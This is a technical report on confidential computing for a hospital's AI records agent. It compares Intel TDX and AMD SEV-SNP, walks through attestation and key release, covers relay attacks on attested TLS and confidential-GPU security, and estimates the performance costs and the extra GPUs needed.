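Intel TDX has also had security flaws. In August 2026, six months after the disclosures from Google's second review, Google Cloud reported more TDX flaws that could let a host bypass attestation checks or decrypt guest memory. Google had already updated its servers.

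Fewer attacks are known on Intel's internal connections than on AMD's, but this is weak evidence that Intel's are safer. Schlüter and colleagues considered studying Intel's for *FABRICKED* but chose AMD's because Intel's checks are proprietary and undocumented, while AMD had published documentation and some source code. Google's reviewers had the same difficulty with Intel's MCHECK firmware. AMD's openness has helped researchers find flaws and gives customers a better idea of what they are trusting.

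At the end of 2026, TDX is still the slightly better choice for the hospital if a provider offers both on fully updated servers. The hypervisor cannot read ciphertext on any TDX server, the hospital can check for the important fixes through attestation, and turning off migration removes the feature behind many of the worst flaws. SEV-SNP has no equivalent setting for the fabric attacks, and the last part of the Mior fix is only now reaching server makers. TDX's advantage does not extend to an attacker with physical access. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used an interposer to interfere with guests on both platforms and forged attestation reports on TDX.

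SEV-SNP becomes more attractive if the hospital wants to keep its password service at level 0 and the provider supports this. Speed and the available confidential GPUs may also decide the choice. An up-to-date AMD server is safer than an Intel server that has gone months without updates. If the hospital chooses SEV-SNP, it should ask for a Zen 5 server with ciphertext hiding on, set a policy that forbids debugging and migration, and hold back the patient records until the provider confirms that it has installed the complete Mior fix.

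## Checking the machine before releasing secrets

The hospital's confidential VM starts without any secrets in it, and the hospital has to check its attestation report before sending the keys.

### The procedure

The hospital runs its verifier on its own premises, together with a key service, which stores keys and releases them under fixed rules. The check has five steps:

1. The verifier sends the guest a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
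2. The guest creates a public key and a private key, and keeps the private key in its protected memory. It hashes the public key together with the challenge and requests an attestation report that contains the hash.
3. The verifier checks the report's signature, the platform's firmware versions, the debug setting and the measurements. It also recomputes the hash.
4. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the disk key with the guest's public key and sends it. The host can carry this message but cannot decrypt it without the private key. The service credentials follow in the same way.
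5. Staff and other hospital systems connect to the agent. Each connection has to end inside the machine that passed the check, not at some other computer along the way.

The key to the model weights belongs to the developer, who can run a separate key service with its own list of acceptable measurements. The developer has to approve the guest's software as well as the hardware, because anyone with full control of the guest can copy the weights out of it. The developer should also require the GPU's own attestation.

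Some cloud providers offer to run the verifier. This saves work, but the hospital would then rely on the provider to judge its own machine.

### What a report contains

| What the verifier needs to know | Intel TDX quote | AMD SEV-SNP report |
|---|---|---|
| Starting software | MRTD, a measurement of the guest's initial memory | Launch measurement |
| Software loaded later | Four run-time measurement registers (RTMRs) | No field |
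| Platform version | Security version numbers | TCB version, which covers the Secure Processor's firmware and the processor's microcode |
| Whether the host can debug the guest | Debug setting | Debug setting in the guest's policy |
| Whether the report answers the challenge | 64 bytes of report data | 64 bytes of report data |
| Which machine produced it | Certificate for the server's key | Chip identifier or provider identifier |

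The guest chooses the 64 bytes of report data, which hold exactly one 512-bit hash. An SEV-SNP report also includes the privilege level of the software that requested it, so if the hospital keeps its password service at level 0, the verifier can refuse a request from Linux at level 2.

On an Intel server, the TDX module writes the report and adds a code that only software on the same server can check. The quoting enclave, a small Intel program that runs in SGX, checks this code and signs the report with its attestation key, producing a quote. According to *SoK*, a study of attestation in public clouds (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a second enclave signs the attestation key with a key that Intel has certified, so the verifier can follow the signatures up to Intel's root certificate.

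TDX therefore still needs SGX, which Intel is dropping after Diamond Rapids. Later servers will need another way to sign quotes, and the hospital's verifier will have to recognise it. The hospital should ask about this before it agrees to move to a newer server.

On an AMD server, the Secure Processor itself signs the report with one of two keys, the VCEK or the VLEK. The VCEK is unique to the chip and its firmware version. The VLEK is derived from a secret that AMD assigns to a cloud provider, and using it lets the provider move guests among its servers. With a VLEK signature, the hospital learns only that the report came from one of that provider's machines.

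### Boot-time and run-time measurements

A boot-time measurement covers what is in the guest's memory before its first instruction runs, and it never changes afterwards. A run-time measurement grows as the guest loads more software. The guest cannot write a value of its choice into a run-time register. It can only extend the register, which combines the old value with the hash of the new item:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of new item)

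Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If the guest loads a malicious driver after a genuine kernel, the driver cannot remove its own entry. To hide it, an attacker would have to find further items that bring the register back to the expected value, which is infeasible with a sound hash function.

On TDX, the MRTD covers the virtual firmware, the guest's own start-up code. According to Eisoldt and colleagues, the firmware and the software it starts typically use the registers like this:

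- RTMR 0 records the firmware's configuration.
- RTMR 1 records the operating system's code, such as the kernel.
- RTMR 2 records the boot configuration, including the kernel's command line and the initial file system.
- RTMR 3 is available for recording events after boot.

Each piece of software measures the next one before starting it. Malicious firmware can record the measurement of a genuine kernel and then start a different one, so the run-time values are only as reliable as the MRTD.

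An SEV-SNP launch measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, so a host could start a different kernel without changing the measurement. Measured direct boot closes this gap. Before launch, the hypervisor puts the hashes of the kernel, initial file system and command line into a table inside the firmware image. The firmware compares each item with the table as the guest starts. The table is part of the measured image, so if the hypervisor writes false hashes into it, the launch measurement changes.

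An SEV-SNP guest can use a virtual TPM to record software that loads later. A TPM is a security chip with registers that can only be extended, and a virtual TPM imitates one in software. The virtual TPM can run inside the guest at privilege level 0, where the host cannot tamper with it. One that runs in the hypervisor gives no protection against a hostile host. On either platform, tools that the agent loads after boot need their own checks.

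### Where the expected values come from

The hospital can hash its own software, but to calculate the expected measurement of the provider's virtual firmware, it needs the firmware's source code and a reproducible build. A reproducible build always produces the same bytes from the same source. Ordinary builds often include details such as the time of compilation, so two builds of the same source can have different hashes. With a reproducible build, the hospital or an outside expert can inspect the source, compile it and confirm that the hash matches the one in the report.

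If the firmware's source code is secret, the hospital can only compare the measurement with a value the provider publishes. A match shows that the machine is running the provider's official firmware, but not what the firmware does.

A transparency log makes it harder for a provider to give one customer a special version of an image. The log is a public list that anyone can check an image against, and its operator can add entries but not quietly remove them. WhatsApp's AI service processes users' messages in SEV-SNP confidential VMs, and NCC Group (2025) reported that the internet company Cloudflare keeps such a log of the service's signed images. A log does not prove that an image is harmless, but a malicious image would leave public evidence.

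Expected values are hard to obtain. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* points out that almost every business laptop and server contains a TPM, but the infrastructure for checking its measurements is missing. The security firm Trail of Bits reports in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that even Meta, WhatsApp's owner, had not achieved full reproducibility.

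Every update to the kernel or firmware also changes a measurement. The hospital has to add the new value before it installs the update and remove the old one afterwards. If the old value remains, a host could start an old kernel with known flaws and still pass the check.

### The hospital's check, with a failure at each step

Suppose the hospital uses TDX and runs the check each time the agent starts:

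| Step | What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The host replies with a report it saved yesterday | The report data does not match today's challenge |
| Obtaining the report | A bug in the guest leaves the report data empty | The verifier finds no hash to compare |
| Signature | The host runs the agent in an ordinary virtual machine and invents a report | The signatures do not lead to Intel's root certificate |
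| Firmware version | The server lacks the fixes from Google's second review | A security version number is below the hospital's minimum |
| Debug setting | The host built a debuggable domain | The debug setting is on |
| Measurements | The host adds a kernel option that opens a login prompt | RTMR 2 is wrong, while the MRTD and RTMR 1 are correct |
| Key release | The hospital updated the kernel but not its list of expected values | The key service refuses, and the agent cannot open its disk |
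| Connection | An attacker passes a genuine report along from another connection | The report does not match the current connection, if the design ties the two together |

The key-release failure is a false alarm, but it is dangerous if staff respond by turning off the check. They need a log that shows which value failed.

A verifier can also miss a failure. Trail of Bits found 28 problems in WhatsApp's system before its launch, eight of them severe. The system's attestation reports contained no challenge, so an attacker who once stole a report and its connection keys could have reused them indefinitely.

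The client also read the firmware's version from the report, where compromised old firmware could have given a false version. AMD's certificate for the VCEK contains the version too, and the firmware cannot forge AMD's signature, so Meta changed the client to check the certificate.

Two other problems involved data that the measurement did not cover. The system loaded settings after the measurement, including environment variables, which are values that programs read when they start. One Linux variable, LD_PRELOAD, makes programs load whatever library it names, so an insider could have used it to run malicious code in a guest whose report looked normal. The hypervisor could also supply false ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. It could have invented a device with access to private memory and used it to extract messages or keys.

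Meta restricted the variables and used a custom bootloader to check the tables. Before launch, it fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed. The lesson for the hospital is to list everything the guest reads at start-up and either measure each item or treat it as hostile input.

### What the cloud providers control

Eisoldt and colleagues examined whether customers of the three largest cloud providers could run this kind of check without trusting the provider. They studied five offerings in early 2025. They left out Azure's TDX machines, which were still in preview, and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, because Amazon both makes that hardware and runs the cloud.

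| Offering | What a customer could check | What the customer had to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, SEV-SNP virtual machines | A stored hardware report; later measurements through a virtual TPM | Microsoft's closed-source firmware and the software layer that contains the virtual TPM |
| Microsoft Azure, SEV-SNP containers | A hardware report with a hash of the customer's rules for its containers | The closed-source virtual machine that enforces the rules |
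| Amazon Web Services, SEV-SNP | A hardware report; firmware that the customer can rebuild from published source | The operating system, which Amazon's tools modify before launch and the report does not cover |
| Google Cloud, SEV-SNP | A hardware report; firmware, against a value Google publishes | Google's closed-source firmware, and an operating system the report does not cover |
| Google Cloud, TDX | A quote that covers the kernel and boot configuration | The closed-source firmware that records those measurements |

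Azure's virtual machines could not request a hardware report directly. Microsoft's software layer requested one at start-up and stored it, so the AMD report never included a customer's challenge. Microsoft's optional verification service accepted a challenge, but this proved only that the service's answer was recent. The service ran in an SGX enclave, and customers could compare the enclave's measurement only with a value from Microsoft.

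Amazon was the only provider with reproducible firmware, but a host could have replaced the customer's operating system without changing the measurement. Customers could turn on Secure Boot, which allows only signed software to start, though the researchers saw no sign of that setting in the attestation report. Amazon's virtual TPM ran outside the protected guest.

None of the five offerings let customers supply their own virtual firmware, and all of them required customers to trust the provider. The researchers conclude that, strictly speaking, this makes the products superfluous. They suggest possible reasons, including laws such as the US CLOUD Act, which can compel providers to disclose data, and the practical difficulty of letting customers supply firmware. Some customers also use confidential computing to protect data from business partners and are content to trust the cloud provider.

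Measuring closed-source firmware still protects the hospital against a curious administrator or a compromised hypervisor, so "superfluous" is too strong. A single dishonest administrator cannot alter the measured firmware without the hospital noticing. An attacker would have to change the provider's official release, so the measurement does not protect the hospital against the provider as a company. An unmeasured operating system is worse, because anyone who controls the host could replace it and ask for the disk key.

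Of the five, Google's TDX offering suited the hospital best, because it was the only one where a customer could identify its own guest from the measurements. A German hospital may face stricter rules, because the certification body gematik requires trusted execution environments for electronic patient records and wants technical barriers that prevent the infrastructure provider from accessing the cryptographic keys.

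These findings are more than a year and a half old. Microsoft was already developing OpenHCL, an open-source version of its software layer, but had not yet put it into its confidential VMs. Before signing, the hospital should ask for the firmware's source, the build instructions and a sample report, and try to reproduce the measurements itself.

### How a relay misleads the client

A valid report proves that a genuine machine exists somewhere, but the hospital also has to know that it is connected to that machine. Most encrypted connections use TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, often inside the certificate.

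*Intra-handshake.fail*, a 2026 research paper, examines designs that send the report during the handshake. In the accompanying slides, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, describe a simple attack on a design that puts only the client's TLS random number in the report:

1. The hospital's client tries to reach the agent, but the attacker intercepts the connection. The client's opening message contains a random number, as every TLS connection does.
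2. The attacker sends the same number to the genuine agent.
3. The agent returns a genuine report that contains the number.
4. The attacker passes the report to the client. The signature, measurements and number are all correct, so the client sends patient records to the attacker.

WhatsApp's system had this design after Meta added the missing challenge. The client's random number stopped attackers from reusing old reports, but not from relaying new ones. Trail of Bits had recommended a stronger method that uses a value derived from the handshake.

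Putting the server's public key in the report makes the attack harder. The attacker can still forward the report, but can't complete the handshake without the matching private key, so the attack works only if that key has leaked. A side channel, a physical attack or an ordinary bug might expose it. Some systems also create the key elsewhere and send it to the guest, which gives another party a copy.

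Weak randomness is another danger. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make a random-number instruction return predictable values while signalling success. A guest could use such a value to create its TLS key and still have a valid attestation report.

The companion paper *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* describes diversion attacks, which send the client to a different machine from the one it was trying to reach, in Intel's RA-TLS protocol and in a draft internet standard. Diversion becomes possible when the report does not identify the particular hardware, according to a draft at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards.

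### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

Sardar and colleagues modelled seven designs in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical description of a protocol. They tested whether a client could accept a report in a session whose secret differs from that of the session in which the server produced the report. A design is secure only if this can't happen.

They tested this for three secrets. Level 1 is the shared secret from the key exchange, level 2 is the key that protects the client's part of the handshake, and level 3 is the key that protects the client's data afterwards. Level 3 matters most to the hospital because that key encrypts the patient records. All seven designs turned out to be insecure:

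| What the report contains | Where developers used it |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS random number | Meta's AI service |
| Separate random challenge | No product listed |
| Early exporter, a value computed from the client's opening message | No product listed |
| Server's public key | No product listed |
| Challenge and early exporter | No product listed |
| Challenge and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium test project, Meta's updated specification |
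| Challenge, server's public key and early exporter | An early version of a draft IETF standard |

A report inside the certificate cannot contain a value derived from the level 3 key, because that key depends on handshake messages that the server sends after the certificate.

CVE-2026-33697 covers the flaw in Cocos AI, a platform for running AI work in confidential VMs. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as vulnerable on both TDX and SEV-SNP, and states that an attacker must first extract the TLS private key. Sardar and colleagues note that the flaw's severity score of 7.5 is higher than Fabricked's 5.9, and they call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing.

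This comparison of scores is misleading. The attack on Cocos AI needs a stolen key, and an attack such as Fabricked is one way to steal it. Someone who can read a guest's memory may also be able to take the patient records directly. The relay still increases the damage, because the attacker can intercept data that the hospital has not yet sent. Designs that include only the client's random number are more vulnerable, because the attacker needs no key from the guest.

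### Replies and fixes

The researchers told Cocos AI's developers about the flaw in October 2025. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina replied in *TLS and TEEs*. They accepted that their design's security rested entirely on the secrecy of one key, and pointed out that an attacker would have to both break the guest's isolation and intercept network traffic.

Cocos AI 0.9.0 replaced the design. As Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, explain, the client and server first complete an ordinary TLS 1.3 handshake. The client then sends a challenge, and both sides use a standard TLS function, called an exporter, to derive a value from the challenge and the connection's secrets. The guest puts this in the report:

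H(public key ‖ exporter(label, challenge))

A relay attacker has one connection to the client and another to the agent. The two connections have different secrets, so their exporter values differ and the client rejects the agent's report, so stealing the TLS private key no longer helps the attacker. The developers describe this as level 2 protection and as an improved form of attestation during the handshake, although their diagram shows the client requesting the report after the handshake.

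Sardar and colleagues also proposed a change to the handshake that would reach level 2, but they now recommend attesting after it. A guest that runs for weeks needs repeated checks anyway, so they see little reason to add a separate mechanism to the handshake. Sardar (2026) outlines post-handshake attestation based on exported authenticators, an existing standard for proving an identity over an open TLS connection.

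Other developers have moved in the same direction. In July 2026, the Confidential Computing Consortium's test project closed its code repository, and one draft standard was withdrawn. In September, Privasys, which makes attested TLS software, switched to attestation after the handshake. Edgeless Systems acknowledged the relay problem in July, but Sardar and colleagues still listed its Contrast product and Meta's AI service as vulnerable in September.

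Researchers have proposed other remedies. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which puts a hash of the server's one-time key-exchange value in the report. An attacker can copy that public value but cannot compute the connection's keys without the matching secret. TLSLatch works with existing TLS software, which would suit the hospital's many components. Sardar and colleagues argue that only a shared secret can prevent relays, and TLSLatch does depend on the guest keeping its one-time secret safe. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds proof that the machine belongs to an organisation the client trusts to prevent physical attacks.

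In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (2026), Steve Van Lare of Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, argues that the flaw lies in one way of using attestation, not in the hardware. Van Lare recommends a pattern called attest-then-provision, which follows the same order as the hospital's check.

The hospital can combine this pattern with the exporter method. Its verifier opens a TLS connection to the guest, requests a report that contains the exporter value, and releases keys over that same connection. One of these keys can be the private key for the agent's website certificate. Nurses can then use an ordinary browser, which cannot check attestation reports, because the certificate shows that they have reached a machine that passed the check. Anyone who stole this key could impersonate the agent until the certificate expired, so the hospital should issue certificates that last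 only a day or so and repeat the full check before each renewal.

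## Adding the GPU and budgeting for the cost

The hospital's verifier has checked the virtual machine, but TDX and SEV-SNP do not protect the memory of the GPU that runs the model. The hospital therefore needs a confidential GPU. It also needs to know how much speed it will lose, because it may have to rent more GPUs to compensate.

### What an ordinary GPU exposes

Suppose the agent sends a patient's record to a model on an ordinary GPU. As with an enclave, the guest must first copy the record into memory the GPU can reach. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) points out that an untrusted hypervisor can read such transfers. The record then crosses PCIe, the link between the processor and the GPU, where someone with equipment attached could copy it. It ends up unencrypted in GPU memory, next to the model's weights and the intermediate values (activations) that the model calculates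 from the record.

The host can also read GPU memory directly. It manages the GPU through address windows called base address registers (BARs). *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that an administrator can normally use these to read and change the GPU's control registers and memory. The provider could copy all 30 GB of weights this way without attacking the virtual machine.

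### How the H100 protects its memory

NVIDIA has not published a full specification of the H100's confidential mode. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of it from NVIDIA's patents and by monitoring its drivers on an AMD server.

Confidential mode turns most of the GPU's memory into a protected region. A firewall blocks the host from reading this region, and the GPU's computing units cannot write results outside it. The data inside is unencrypted because the memory chips are in the same package as the GPU, and the threat model excludes attackers who open the package to probe them.

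The firewall also hides most control registers. Gu and colleagues read the H100's whole 16 MB register window from the host, four bytes at a time. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value, compared with only 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not documented what all of these locations do, so outsiders cannot tell whether leaving them readable is safe.

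The GPU depends on a confidential VM at the other end of the link. When the guest's driver starts the GPU, the two use a standard called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) to agree on a secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different channels. A prompt then travels like this:

1. The guest encrypts the prompt in its private memory.
2. It copies the ciphertext into a staging buffer, a block of shared memory that both the guest and the GPU can reach.
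3. One of the GPU's copy engines fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region.
4. The answer comes back through a staging buffer, encrypted with a different key.

Both sides also keep a counter that changes with every message. If the host puts an old ciphertext back in the buffer, the counter no longer matches and the check fails. NVIDIA's software does all of this automatically, so the hospital can run its model unmodified.

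Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its management commands but leaves some of the surrounding data readable, including the commands' positions in the queue. A host could change those positions to repeat, skip or reorder commands. The researchers also found that the time a large transfer takes can reveal its size.

Researchers could not fully examine the path that prompts and weights take, because NVIDIA's CUDA software, which programs use to run work on the GPU, is closed source. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides some evidence. In its test, 8.25 GiB moved from a newer B200 GPU to a guest, and 8.44 GiB passed through the guest's decryption software. This indicates that bulk data crosses the link encrypted, but does not prove that every smaller item does.

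### Attesting the GPU together with the virtual machine

A host could offer the guest a GPU with altered firmware, or one with confidential mode off, so the guest has to check the GPU before using it:

1. The guest sends the GPU a random challenge. The GPU returns a signed report that contains the challenge and 64 measurement records covering its firmware and configuration.
2. The guest follows the signatures up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of that certificate, in case the driver supplies a false one, and asks NVIDIA whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.
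3. It downloads the expected measurements for that driver and firmware version from NVIDIA and compares them with the report.
4. If everything matches, the guest marks the GPU as ready for work.

The GPU derives its signing key from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of its firmware. Altered firmware would therefore produce a different key, which NVIDIA's certificates would not cover.

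The hospital's verifier is outside the server, so it also has to learn the result. It can rely on the guest to do the check if the guest's measurement covers the checking program. Alternatively, the guest can forward the GPU's report along with its own. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, in which a key service checks both reports before releasing any keys. The GPU's report does not identify the model, so the guest itself has to check the weights against a known hash.

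In Schambach and colleagues' tests, checking a TDX guest and an H200 GPU together took 1.16 seconds on average. The process would probably take longer in a hospital, because the verifier in the tests ran on the same server and Intel's certificates were already stored there. The team also had to skip some checks, because the server was a pre-production machine and the verifier did not recognise all of the H200's measurements. Even several seconds would matter little for an agent that runs all day.

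### Letting the GPU into private memory

The staging buffer slows transfers because the processor has to encrypt and copy everything that passes through it. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one processor core at a time did this work for each GPU, which limited transfers to roughly 10 GB a second. Using more threads did not help.

A newer PCIe standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), removes the buffer. Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. TDISP uses SPDM to authenticate the device, and hardware at each end of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic. The host assigns the device to a guest. The guest locks the device's configuration, inspects the device, and decides whether to accept it. In the Linux kernel's *PCI/TSM* code, acceptance moves the device from a "locked" state to a "run" state and makes it part of the guest's trusted computing base. The GPU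 can then fetch a prompt directly from the guest's private memory, without a staging copy or software encryption.

The guest has to trust the GPU more in return. With a staging buffer, the GPU receives only what the guest sends. A GPU that can read private memory might also read records that the agent never meant to send, so attestation matters even more.

In late 2026 the hospital should still expect a staging buffer, because support is incomplete at several levels:

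| Component | Support for direct protected access |
|---|---|
| Server processors | Fourth-generation EPYC and fifth-generation Xeon lack it; AMD and Intel planned it for later generations |
| GPUs | Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, use staging buffers; NVIDIA was expected to add support with the next generation, Blackwell |
| NVIDIA's drivers | Version 590 uses staging buffers on both generations; version 595 still did on a B200 server in mid-2026 |
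| Linux, shared code | Version 6.19 added device authentication and link encryption |
| Linux on AMD | Developers proposed code for locking and accepting devices in February 2026 |
| Linux on Intel | Developers proposed code for link encryption in March 2026, aiming for version 7.1 |

Linux support is arriving in stages. Kardashevskiy (2026), who submitted AMD's patches, lists four: link encryption, locking and accepting a device, access to private memory, and device attestation. Xu (2026) describes Intel's patches as covering only link encryption, a prerequisite for trusted device assignment. A provider that advertises TDX Connect or SEV-TIO may therefore offer only link encryption, which helps against someone tapping PCIe but does not remove the staging buffer.

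### Models that need several GPUs

The hospital's model fits on one 80 GB H100, but a larger model may need several GPUs, which exchange data over fast links called NVLink. NVIDIA (2025) lists a mode called Protected PCIe for servers with eight Hopper GPUs. According to Gu and colleagues, this mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. Anyone who could tap those links inside the server could read the model's activations.

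Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic. On B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that encryption cut the bandwidth of direct copies between GPUs by 11–18% and raised the delay for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The effect on a whole model depends on how much its GPUs communicate. They tested MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, with 32 requests at a time, each with 1,024 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. Throughput, in tokens generated per second, fell by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so splitting the model across eight gained little.

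When Asad and Grunseid cut the output to 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14.4%. The GPUs exchange much more data while processing a prompt than while generating each new token, and a short answer makes prompt processing a larger share of the run. Agents often read a long document and reply with a short command, so a benchmark based on long answers may underestimate their loss.

Splitting a model across servers is worse because confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so data has to pass through the CPU. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB a second between confidential servers, compared with 40 GB a second between ordinary ones.

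### What the virtual machine costs

The agent's browser, shell and document index run on the processor, so the confidential VM affects their speed too. Misono and colleagues compared confidential and ordinary virtual machines on a 96-core AMD EPYC 9654P and on a server with two 56-core Intel Xeon Platinum 8570s, without a GPU:

| Test | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 2.9% lower | 7.9% lower |
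| Allocating 32 GB of memory for the first time | 59% longer | 92% longer |
| Instructions that need the hypervisor | 240% longer | 472% longer |
| BERT, a small language model, on a large virtual machine | 16% lower throughput | 18% lower throughput |
| BERT, with idle polling | 2.3% lower | 4.3% lower |
| Heavy network traffic (TCP) | 21% lower throughput | 60% lower throughput |
| Encrypted web requests | 10% fewer | 31% fewer |
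| Encrypted web requests, with idle polling | 4% fewer | 10% fewer |

Memory encryption itself adds little overhead. Memory is slow to allocate the first time because the guest must accept each page before using it. A second allocation of the same memory took about as long as on an ordinary machine.

Waiting can slow a confidential VM more than computing does. Each time an idle virtual processor halts, it hands control to the hypervisor, and that handover is slow in a confidential VM. In the BERT test under TDX, the VM called the hypervisor about 99,000 times a second, largely because its threads kept going to sleep and waking up. With idle polling, the virtual processor keeps checking for work instead of halting, but it then appears fully busy to the host all the time. Halt polling is a compromise that checks for a limited period before halting. The hospital should test halt polling, since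 an agent spends much of its day waiting for websites and the model.

The slowdown in the heavy TCP test has a different cause. Network traffic also goes through shared buffers, and the extra copying used up the processors' time. When Misono and colleagues forced an ordinary virtual machine to use the same kind of buffer, it lost nearly as much, 19% on AMD and 57% on Intel. The records agent is unlikely to reach this limit, because the Intel machine was moving about 300 gigabits a second before the slowdown. Storage bandwidth barely fell, but each small disk operation took 16 microseconds longer on SEV-SNP and 54 microseconds longer on TDX, which could slow searches of the document index.

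### What the confidential GPU costs

Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on an H100 rented from Microsoft Azure, and confidential mode reduced throughput by 4–8%. The loss shrank as they lengthened the inputs and increased the batch size, the number of requests the GPU processes together.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses on Google Cloud. Throughput fell by 15.0% for Mistral-7B and by 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which dropped from 993.80 to 820.31 tokens a second. The paper gives these reductions as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the confidential throughput instead of the ordinary throughput.

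The H200 results from Schambach and colleagues need a similar correction. They report throughput overheads of 62.8% for single requests and 35.0% for batches of 64, but the time between tokens grew by only 73.9% and 35.2%, which fits throughput losses of roughly 40% and 26%.

| Study | GPU and host | Model and software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, AMD server | Llama 2 7B, vLLM | 7.5%, falling to 4.4% with larger batches and inputs |
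| Wang and colleagues | H100, TDX | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200, TDX | Llama 3.1 8B, TensorRT-LLM | About 40% for single requests, 26% for batches of 64 |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, TDX | Qwen3-8B, unmodified SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, TDX | Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |

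### Why the results differ

A GPU does its calculations at almost full speed in confidential mode. The delay comes from communicating with the processor, and much of it is a fixed amount for each step, in which the model generates one token for every request in the batch. If a step normally takes t milliseconds and confidential mode adds c, the share of throughput lost is:

c / (t + c)

Asad and Grunseid tested a B200 running a 9-billion-parameter model with the vLLM serving software and a batch size of eight. An ordinary step took 4.51 milliseconds and confidential mode added 2.28, so throughput fell by 34%. Adding the same delay to a 20-millisecond step would reduce throughput by only 10%. Larger batches, longer inputs and bigger models all lengthen the step, so the delay becomes a smaller share of the total time. A faster GPU shortens the step and increases the percentage loss, which helps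 explain the poor results for small models on the H200 and B200.

Most of the 2.28 milliseconds came from sending commands. Each command took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, and vLLM sent about 185 of them per step. The extra 12 microseconds per command is a lower bound, since in another test 181 commands added 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds each. Software can avoid most of this delay with CUDA graphs, which record a series of commands and replay them as one. In the 181-command test, recording the whole step cut the confidential slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

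SGLang, another serving program, slowed down for a different reason. It normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish. A patch that moves the copying to a separate thread cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential mode.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor with an interest in low figures, and their result of under 1% comes from a 72-billion-parameter model whose long steps would hide some of the delay. But they explain the high figures as well as the low ones, and their measurements show that the software version can matter more than the choice of GPU. The hospital should ask whether its serving software includes the patch. It should also load the weights into GPU memory once at start-up and keep them there, because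 reloading them for every request would be too slow. On the B200, transfers from the processor ran at 3.5–10 GB a second instead of about 52, so loading 30 GB would take 3–9 seconds instead of 0.6.

The gap between the two H100 studies is harder to explain. They used different models, processors and loads, and Wang and colleagues did not measure where the time went.

### How many GPUs to rent

Making up for an 8% loss of throughput takes more than 8% extra hardware, because the added GPUs are slower too. If f is the fraction of throughput lost, the number of GPUs needed is the original number divided by (1 − f). At an 8% loss, a load that needed 100 ordinary GPUs would need 100 / 0.92 ≈ 108.7 confidential ones, which rounds up to 109.

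| Throughput lost | Measurement | GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | B200, patched SGLang, varying the number of requests | 101 |
| 8% | H100, Llama 2 7B, upper end of the range | 109 |
| 15.0% | H100, Mistral-7B | 118 |
| 17.5% | H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 122 |
| 38.9% | B200, unmodified SGLang, 64 requests at a time | 164 |

The percentages in Wang and colleagues' paper directly give the extra hardware needed. Their 21.1% for Qwen3 means 21.1 more GPUs for every 100, or 122 in total after rounding up.

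Meeting a target for response time may take more GPUs than this. Wang and colleagues also ran tests with a fixed number of requests running on each GPU. With 32 requests, Qwen3's median wait for the first token was 2.9 seconds in ordinary mode and 20.8 seconds in confidential mode, because the confidential GPU had already reached its limit. With 24 requests, the median request took 8.9% longer than in ordinary mode. A provider with 100 ordinary GPUs handling 32 requests each would need 134 confidential GPUs to handle the same 3,200 requests at 24 per GPU. The limit is somewhere between 24 and 32, so a test with the provider's own traffic could save a good deal of money.

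The same study's waiting-time figures are misleading. Wang and colleagues sent Qwen3 five requests a second, although the GPU could finish only about one a second in the fixed-concurrency test. Even without protection, the average wait for the first token was more than six minutes, so the 27.8% increase they report mostly reflects a longer queue.

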